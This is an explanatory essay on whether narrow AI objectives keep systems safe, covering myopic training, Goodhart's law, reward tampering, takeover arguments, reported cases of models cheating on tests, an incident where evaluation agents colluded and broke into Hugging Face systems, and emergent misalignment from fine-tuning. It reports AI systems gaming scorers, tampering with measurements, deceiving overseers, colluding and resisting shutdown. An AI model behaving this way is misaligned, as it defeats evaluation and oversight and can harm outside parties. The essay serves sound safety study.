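In a 10,000-minute run, ordinary training would teach the temperature controller to connect the backup, because giving up reward for five minutes leads to thousands of minutes with reward. MONA trains the controller on each minute separately. A minute spent on the backup earns nothing and a minute of heating earns about 1 point, so the controller learns to connect the backup only if the overseer's approval makes up the difference. An overseer could approve of connecting the backup and disapprove of diverting the building's generator, and later rewards would not train the controller to ignore that judgement.

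Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with a causal influence diagram, the kind Everitt and colleagues used for CAIS. A system has an incentive to control a variable if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. Ordinary training produces such chains through every later state and reward, whereas with MONA they lead only through the immediate result, its reward and its approval. The system therefore still has a reason to mislead the person who gives the approval, but not to prepare a trick that raises its reward several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues call such a trick multi-step reward hacking, where a reward hack is any behaviour that scores well in a way the designer wouldn't want.

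They tested MONA in three settings, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, for the first two.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The program from the model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

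In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a model that used cash flow and ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

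The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block its view and then push in both. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. When the approval was very inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but at some horizons it could still do the job without learning to block the camera.

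This is direct evidence that the training horizon can determine whether a system learns a harmful plan, at least in small settings built to show it. The first two settings had only two steps each. Ordinary training also doesn't always produce such a plan. In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They sometimes tried sharing out the wins at very low prices, but returned to ordinary bidding under both training methods. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training setup and treat the result as inconclusive.

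MONA also fails if information about outcomes leaks into the approval. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model learned to slant its summaries to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. A laboratory would have the same problem if it judged a planner's routes by whether the finished drugs sold well.

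MONA can find the best possible strategy if the overseer's approval is perfect, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point. But it won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be very unlikely to produce that move. They present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

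### When training produces a different goal

All of this concerns the objective that developers write down, but a trained system may pursue a different one. This can happen even when the written objective is correct, if the system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour in new conditions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose developers train the temperature controller only in one-hour runs, with no access to a backup supply. The goals "keep the reading right until the run ends" and "keep the reading right for as long as possible" then lead to the same behaviour and the same score of 58.2, so training can't distinguish them. If the laboratory later adds a switch for a backup supply, a controller with the second goal will use it, even in a one-hour run.

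Drexler argues that rewards in reinforcement learning are information for the training process, and that the resulting system doesn't value them. For instance, when DeepMind researchers trained one agent on many Atari games, they couldn't add up the scores as if they measured a single utility, and had to rescale them to make the agent learn. This is a good argument against assuming that every trained system values reward. But if Drexler is right, training a system on a narrow reward doesn't guarantee that it will have a narrow goal.

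An accident in the loan experiment shows how loosely a reward can determine behaviour. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and kept encoding it in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before their training began. They also accept that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that developers have given a "character" might still pursue a reward hack that its training never encouraged. The researcher Richard Ngo raised this worry about short-sighted training in 2020.

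One reply is to offer the temptation during training. If the one-hour runs include a backup switch, a controller whose goal is to last as long as possible will use it and score 55, while one whose goal is limited to the run will score 58.2, so training will favour the second. The camera experiment gives this some support. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed that behaviour about as quickly as it taught a new agent the right one. For a small controller with few inputs, engineers could probably test most of the relevant temptations, or remove the switch.

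This works less well for a component with a foundation model inside, because nobody can list every temptation such a system might meet. If the system had a lasting goal and enough information about how developers train models, it could also leave the switch alone during training so that they wouldn't change its goal. This is the old argument about protecting one's final goals, and it applies only if the system already has a lasting goal. A narrow objective gives the system no reason to acquire one, but its earlier general training might have supplied one. Finding out whether it did would take experiments on trained models.

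### Do long tasks need lasting goals?

Drexler had answered Nate Soares's warning about a cancer-curing system, but Soares raised a different difficulty in a 2023 essay. A system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks has to keep getting around unforeseen obstacles. If a supplier goes bankrupt or an experiment fails, it changes the plan and continues towards the same result. Soares argued that, judged by behaviour, this is what it means to want something. If he is right, developers can't expect a system that spends ten years finding a drug to have no lasting goal. Such a system may also treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle.

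The argument is persuasive for the single-agent laboratory, but it doesn't show that every part of a long project needs a lasting goal. The temperature controller corrects one disturbance after another and stops at the end of the run. Such persistence is dangerous only if the system also treats people's decisions as disturbances and has the time and means to resist them. A pharmaceutical company can already work on a drug for ten years with employees who work fixed hours, change jobs and retire. The company records the goal in its plans, budgets and contracts, so no single employee has to protect it.

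MONA suggests how a trained system could take part in such a project. The overseer rewards each step that seems likely to help, so training doesn't have to wait ten years for the final result. This works only as far as people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, can recognise a good step. They can probably judge a routine synthesis. But if the system proposed a research strategy as strange as Move 37, they would have to reject it or approve it without understanding it. A developer who trained for the final result instead might get a better drug.

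Drexler's reply also leaves goals in the wider system. He accepts that an economy of bounded services would, as a whole, tend towards self-preservation, better technology and more resources, because people retain services that are useful and keep working. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the growth of plants towards light, and says that treating them as the will of a single agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. For example, a company that sells a translation service can fight hard to stay in business even if the service itself has no goal of avoiding replacement.

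## What goes wrong when the goal is a measured quantity?

A temperature controller that looks only an hour ahead has little reason to seek power, but it can still ruin a batch or poison a chemist. Suppose the chemist asks for 70 °C. The controller's score depends on the reading from a thermometer probe, which leaves room for three kinds of failure:

- **The reading is wrong.** Solid product forms a crust on the probe, which reads 70 °C while the liquid is at 90 °C.
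- **The system alters the reading.** A controller that can also move a robot arm puts the probe in a water bath that stays at 70 °C.
- **The score leaves something out.** The liquid really is at 70 °C, but solvent vapour is leaking into the room.

The controller gets a perfect score in all three cases, so making it better at its task wouldn't help. Each case needs a different remedy. Regular calibration would reveal the crust, but it wouldn't stop a system from moving the probe afterwards, and even an accurate probe that nothing can move wouldn't detect vapour.

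### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this can happen, following earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant. The laboratory's molecule generator illustrates this well because it searches for molecules that the property predictor rates highly.

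**Regressional** Goodhart comes from ordinary prediction error. The molecules with the highest predicted potency include many that the predictor overrated. If true potencies and prediction errors are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread out, a molecule predicted to be 4 points above the mean will on average be only 2 points above it. The search still helps, but less than the predictions suggest, and engineers can correct for the difference with Bayes' rule. Demski and Garrabrant think this is probably the easiest form to overcome.

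**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range where the proxy worked. Larger molecules may have bound more tightly in the training data, but a molecule ten times larger than any of those may not dissolve. This is why the predictor has to flag structures unlike its training data.

**Causal** Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns to rate answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the model may learn to reward length. Choosing the answers it rates highest then produces longer answers that are no better.

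**Adversarial** Goodhart occurs when something manipulates the proxy on purpose, as the controller with the robot arm does. In 2022, *Scaling Laws* described its models as too weak to do this but said later systems might be capable of it.

The crust on the probe is an example of Goodhart's law if it forms only because the controller has learned to use bursts of full power, which bake product onto the probe. In that case, optimisation has broken the link between the reading and the temperature, and testing the probe with an older, gentler controller wouldn't have revealed the problem. If the crust would have formed under any controller, it is an ordinary sensor fault.

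El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose true potency runs from 0 to 10 and the predictor is never wrong by more than 1. The top-rated molecule is then within 2 points of the best one available, however many the generator examines. Now suppose that for one molecule in a thousand the predictor returns 20 regardless of the truth. A search through 10 candidates has only a 1% chance of including such a molecule, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly includes several, and the generator will choose one of them. If these molecules are otherwise typical, the one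 it chooses will be no better on average than one picked at random. If the chemical group that causes the predictor's error also makes molecules toxic, the chosen molecule will be toxic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to cases like this, where the error isn't independent of the goal.

### Interfering with the measurement

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied tampering with an imaginary device called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it:

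- A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward, would set the box to show the highest reward.
- A goal-seeking agent would have the box produce the observations that count as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next observation correctly, would have the box produce something easy to guess.
- A knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone most of the time, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about.

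For the first agent, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it must be that a box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this, and *r* its average reward without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Not trying it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

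*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

Doing the real job well delays an agent's switch to using the box but doesn't prevent it. An agent with an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure, and one with an average of 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment modify the agent's code. Once the box supplies full reward, the agent can lose reward only if a change to its code makes it stop using the box. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. A goal about one sensor can therefore lead an agent to tamper with the sensor and then preserve itself, if it looks far enough ahead. But these agents are theoretical ideals that no computer could run, and several of the arguments are informal.

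An engineer can look for the same danger in a real design with a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the information it receives. In a diagram of the controller with a robot arm, two paths lead from its decisions to its score:

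```
[heater power] --> liquid temperature --> probe reading --> <score>
[arm movement] --> probe position ------> probe reading --> <score>
```

Designers want the controller to use only the upper path. If they remove the arm, the lower path disappears, and so does the incentive to move the probe. An incentive is possible only where there is a path, though a path doesn't guarantee one. The engineer still has to check that the diagram matches the vessel. If full heater power can boil away enough liquid to leave the probe in the air, the diagram needs a path from the heater to the probe's surroundings.

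A second thermometer can increase the controller's incentive to tamper if the controller steers by one thermometer and is scored on the other. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate when its reward program relies on the same ones. With separate thermometers, the controller can falsify the one used for scoring without losing any information.

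Removing the path isn't always possible, so Everitt and colleagues also consider changing how an agent evaluates its plans. In one example, an agent on a grid should collect diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain squares lets the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary agent changes the rewards so that rocks and diamonds are both valuable, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward program, and takes into account that the program may change later, avoids the user and collects rocks. If the same agent plans as though the program will never change, it doesn't avoid the user or tamper with the rewards, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

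Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent's model of the world represents, not on the raw sensor reading. A controller that had put its probe in a water bath would still represent the liquid as cold, so it would gain nothing. For this to work, the reward program must interpret the model correctly, and the model must be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than tampering, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

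### Would every advanced agent take over its reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced agents would tamper even with a perfect measurement. Cohen explained the paper's thought experiment on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward.

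From its past data, the agent can't tell whether the reward depends on the number on the box or on the number that the camera sees. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward would go up, because the camera's signal is what the agent receives. From then on, the agent would do best by controlling the camera and preventing anyone from interfering, and people would be the most likely to interfere. The argument needs six assumptions, roughly as follows:

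1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of experimenting, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
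6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The temperature controller does not meet the first, second and fifth assumptions. It forms no hypotheses about cameras or people, and it can only change the heater's power. A synthesis planner built on a foundation model may meet the first assumption, but the frozen version receives no reward and does not learn from experiments. Its routes must also pass checks by the script and the chemist. A service that develops other components could come closer to meeting all six assumptions, especially if it keeps learning and can run any code it writes.

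In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates the probability of a resulting catastrophe by assigning his own probabilities to the paper's assumptions. Other people could reasonably assign very different probabilities, so his estimate is less secure than the paper's argument.

Critics mostly object to an earlier step in the argument, the idea that reinforcement learning produces a system whose goal is reward. Drexler's argument against that idea applies here too. Alex Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued similarly in a 2022 essay that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained system may never represent reward as a goal. But a model can learn to manipulate scores without pursuing reward in general, if manipulation worked during training. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid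 the problem, including short horizons and imitation of people, along with their concerns about each.

### Effects that nobody measures

Engineers can deal with the solvent vapour by installing a detector and adding its reading to the score. This works for a known danger, but the score may leave out others. Suppose the controller gets a cooling valve as well as a heater. It might keep the temperature steadiest by running both at full power, so that it can immediately correct a change in either direction. That would waste electricity and wear out the valve, neither of which affects the score.

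An impact penalty tries to discourage side effects without listing them all:

score = task score − λ × (difference between the world and a baseline)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting it too low is dangerous, as in the backup supply example, but if it is too high, the system does best by doing nothing. The designers also have to choose a baseline, and each obvious choice has a defect.

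If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the system gains by stopping people from changing things. A laboratory robot would score better if it took a flask out of the chemist's hands and put it back on the shelf.

The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for saving a batch from an overheated vessel. The batch would have burned without the robot, so the saved batch counts as a difference from the baseline. After collecting its 10 points, the robot can reduce the penalty by burning the batch, which researchers call offsetting.

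Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment* removes the incentive to burn the batch. But if the robot opened a solvent valve a minute ago, doing nothing now means leaving it open, and closing it counts as a change.

Turner has proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the system's own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking the reactor reduces that ability and obtaining the supplier's password increases it, so the method penalises both. This addresses power-seeking more directly than comparing states of the world does. But the penalty depends on the system's abilities, so it might be very small for releasing vapour that makes the chemist ill. A capable system might also build a second program to act for it while its own measured abilities stay the same.

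Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that human preferences are too complex to write down, and that a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers could usually fix the objective. Their conclusion depends on the system's capabilities and surroundings as well as its goal. The controller's surroundings are simple enough for engineers to list most of what a heater can affect, but they can't do this for an agent that buys chemicals and sends emails.

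### Language models that cheat on tests

Evaluators have found tampering by language models whose target is a test score. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gave models software and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks in RE-Bench, and METR found it in every run of one of these tasks. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring program in RE-Bench may have prompted o3 to cheat and made the program easier to get around. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

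In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3 instead wrote a program that found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. This improved the measured speed without making the calculation any faster.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these cases. After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then tried different instructions on another task, with 20 runs for each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95%. With so few runs, the increase could be due to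 chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 70% of runs, though METR cautions that the model could probably tell that this scenario was artificial.

These rates may be too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and having another model review the transcripts. When it compared the two methods on an older model, each missed cases the other found. But METR considered the cheating it saw fairly harmless, because o3 described what it was doing and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways. It warned developers against simply punishing the cheating they detect, since this could teach models to hide it. Fixing the flaw in the scoring program would be safer.

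A year later, cheating made one of METR's own measurements almost useless. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
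|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

These three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measure of the model's abilities. Evaluators also use test scores as a proxy for ability, so a model that games a test makes its abilities harder to judge.

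### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had a task that an automatic scorer would mark. Some agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

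METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined an attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to pass by deceiving the scorer. The attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how the scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal the answers. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

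The agents made much of this effort because they assumed that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included such a check, and that the agents could have passed without the effort. To predict what the agents did, an analyst would therefore have needed to know what they expected the scoring program to contain, as well as what it actually contained.

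METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for other agents, so it is too simple to say that each agent maximised its own score. The investigation also has limits. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the investigators' records missed a small part of the activity.

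Still, the incident is strong evidence that a narrow, measured target doesn't confine a system with broad abilities and access. Passing one test is a very narrow goal, but the agents treated another company's computers as a means to it. The temperature controller couldn't do anything similar with its scoring program, because it can't look for the program and has no network to search. Its narrow goal makes its intended behaviour easy to describe, but its limited inputs and outputs do more to keep it harmless.

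### Using an observable goal to find faults

A measured goal lets engineers define a deviation, record it and test whether they would catch it. For the crusted probe, a deviation could be a gap of more than one degree between the controller's thermometer and an independent one. The script would log both readings every second and cut the heat when the gap exceeded that limit. Before using the system, the engineers could put one probe in a water bath and check that the script stopped the run.

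They could also check the reading against the heater's power, which isn't measured with a thermometer. Suppose the room is at 20 °C, the reaction gives off no heat, and the vessel loses 4 watts for each degree it is above room temperature. Holding the liquid at 70 °C then takes 200 watts, and holding it at 90 °C takes 280. If the log shows a steady reading of 70 °C and an average heater power of 280 watts, something is wrong with the reading. This check works even if both thermometers have the same crust.

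METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had a rule for what counted as cheating and a record of each run. Someone who disputes the rule can recalculate the result with a different one. An analyst reviewing the drug-finding agent's emails and purchases would also have a record, but would first have to decide which of them departed from the goal "find a drug".

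## Does training for a narrow task produce a narrow system?

Checks like these work because the temperature controller can do very little except heat a vessel. A synthesis planner built on a foundation model is assigned only one job, but it could do many others if asked, such as writing a threatening email or explaining how to pick a lock. This difference between its assignment and its abilities would matter less if training for one task removed the abilities that the task doesn't need.

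### Why optimisation might strip out other abilities

Drexler expects strong optimisation to have roughly this effect. He notes that a competitive race car can't carry a busload of passengers. His argument about wasted computation also applies to unused skills if developers penalise size and running cost, and he expects abilities far from the task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent". Developers can set the penalty above the real price of computing just to keep a system small. They can also connect the system to outside tools during training, since a planner that can call a toxicity predictor gains little from learning toxicology itself.

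The prediction is compatible with the wide knowledge that a good translator needs. Drexler points to a Google network that learned twelve language pairs with no more parameters than the company's model for a single pair, and translated nearly as well. It covered more language pairs but still only translated text. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

Developers now often build components in a way that doesn't meet the condition behind the prediction. They take a foundation model and give it instructions, or they fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a fairly small set of examples. Instructions don't change the network at all. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside it, but usually not how many there are. Suppose the laboratory's team scores its planner like this:

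score = accuracy of the routes − *c* × number of parameters

If the team trains planners of various sizes from scratch and *c* is large, the best planner will have no parameters to spare for limericks. If the team fine-tunes a model with ten billion parameters, the last term is the same whatever the model learns, so the score doesn't favour losing the limericks, though chemistry training might happen to overwrite them. The prediction therefore applies to systems that developers build for a task under real cost pressure, and much less to general models they assign to one.

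### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change how it behaves in others, as Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. On eight open-ended questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The journal version of their paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

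The effect didn't appear in control experiments where the training data contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational, as Jeremiah Giordani recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the answers.

Researchers at OpenAI then repeated the experiment in other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question using a model. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. For example, when asked for ten quick ways to make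 money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, which makes it harder to screen training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code took 75%. They also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score and had no bad text to imitate, but it still became misaligned outside the subject of its training.

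Learning to cheat on tests can have a similar effect. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider change, which fits the earlier result with "educational" insecure code. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

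### Why does the change spread?

One explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognise when the subject is medicine. If the training data contains only medical questions, the model can skip the second part and still fit the data just as well. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper. To produce a model that gave bad advice only in the chosen subject, they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. The general change fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable.

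Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried another way to get the narrow version by varying the learning schedule. They hoped to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This complicates Drexler's argument, because here the pressure to find an efficient solution favours a broad change in behaviour. Developers who want a narrow change may have to train on other subjects too, if only to penalise changes there.

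Wang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

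Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model takes on a general evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

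Misalignment also depended on the format of the data, falling by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by suppressing patterns of internal activity. Suppressing a pattern found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but suppressing one found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%, so a single "evil" pattern can't account for every case.

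The two explanations may be partly compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a character most in situations that resemble the training data. Either way, the laboratory's team should start by testing a fine-tuned planner on questions close to its training data. But the team can't assume that questions far from that data are safe. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random word fragments to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance didn't reliably predict these changes.

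### How reliable is the effect?

The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and excluded test items from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated:

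shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. If 60% of a model's answers were deceptive before training and 80% were deceptive afterwards, the shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same questions had shifts close to zero, so the questions alone didn't cause the shifts.

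These figures are uncertain, partly because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Ministral lost some general ability, which may have raised its score. Qwen's excellent result may come from its unusual design, which meant that the fine-tuning method adjusted one important type of connection in only 16 of its 64 layers. The original eight questions can also miss changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but the separate test for discrimination showed a shift of 0.18.

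A low rate of misaligned answers may not show that a model has learned anything malicious. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological preferences. Neither dataset contained malicious content, but 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on the first and 4.52% after training on the second. Another group had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code.

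Developers can reduce the effect with fairly little effort. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. Five showed negligible emergent misalignment, but the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by giving it 35 short training steps on good examples, even when the examples were about health. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and realign them.

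Some remedies may also hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues describe work by Jan Dubiński and others in which models passed the standard tests but became misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. A clean score on eight general questions wouldn't be enough, so the laboratory's team would have to test the planner as the laboratory uses it, with its real instructions and inputs.

### Do narrow skills need broad training?

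The team could avoid inheriting a general model's abilities by training a planner from scratch on chemical reactions, but some skills may be very hard to learn this way. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, demonstrate the difficulty with an artificial puzzle. A network receives a 64-digit string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which positions count.

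The 16 positions form four groups of four. When Michaud and colleagues also trained networks on a separate exercise for each group, 27 of 40 learned the full puzzle within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the full puzzle alone. The number of possibilities may explain the difference. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four exercises only has to combine their answers.

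A synthesis planner might similarly need to learn some broader chemistry before it could learn to plan routes. But Michaud and colleagues stress that the puzzle is contrived and that many real tasks don't require broader training first. Developers can train a self-driving car, for example, without first teaching it to read the web. The result shows that a narrow skill can depend on broader training, but the team would have to find out whether route planning does.

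If it does, the team could train a broad network and then prune it, cutting away the parts the task doesn't need. Pruning would be easy if each skill occupied its own set of neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles and removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family. After they had pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining often brought back some skill at the second family. How much came back depended on the random numbers each network started with.

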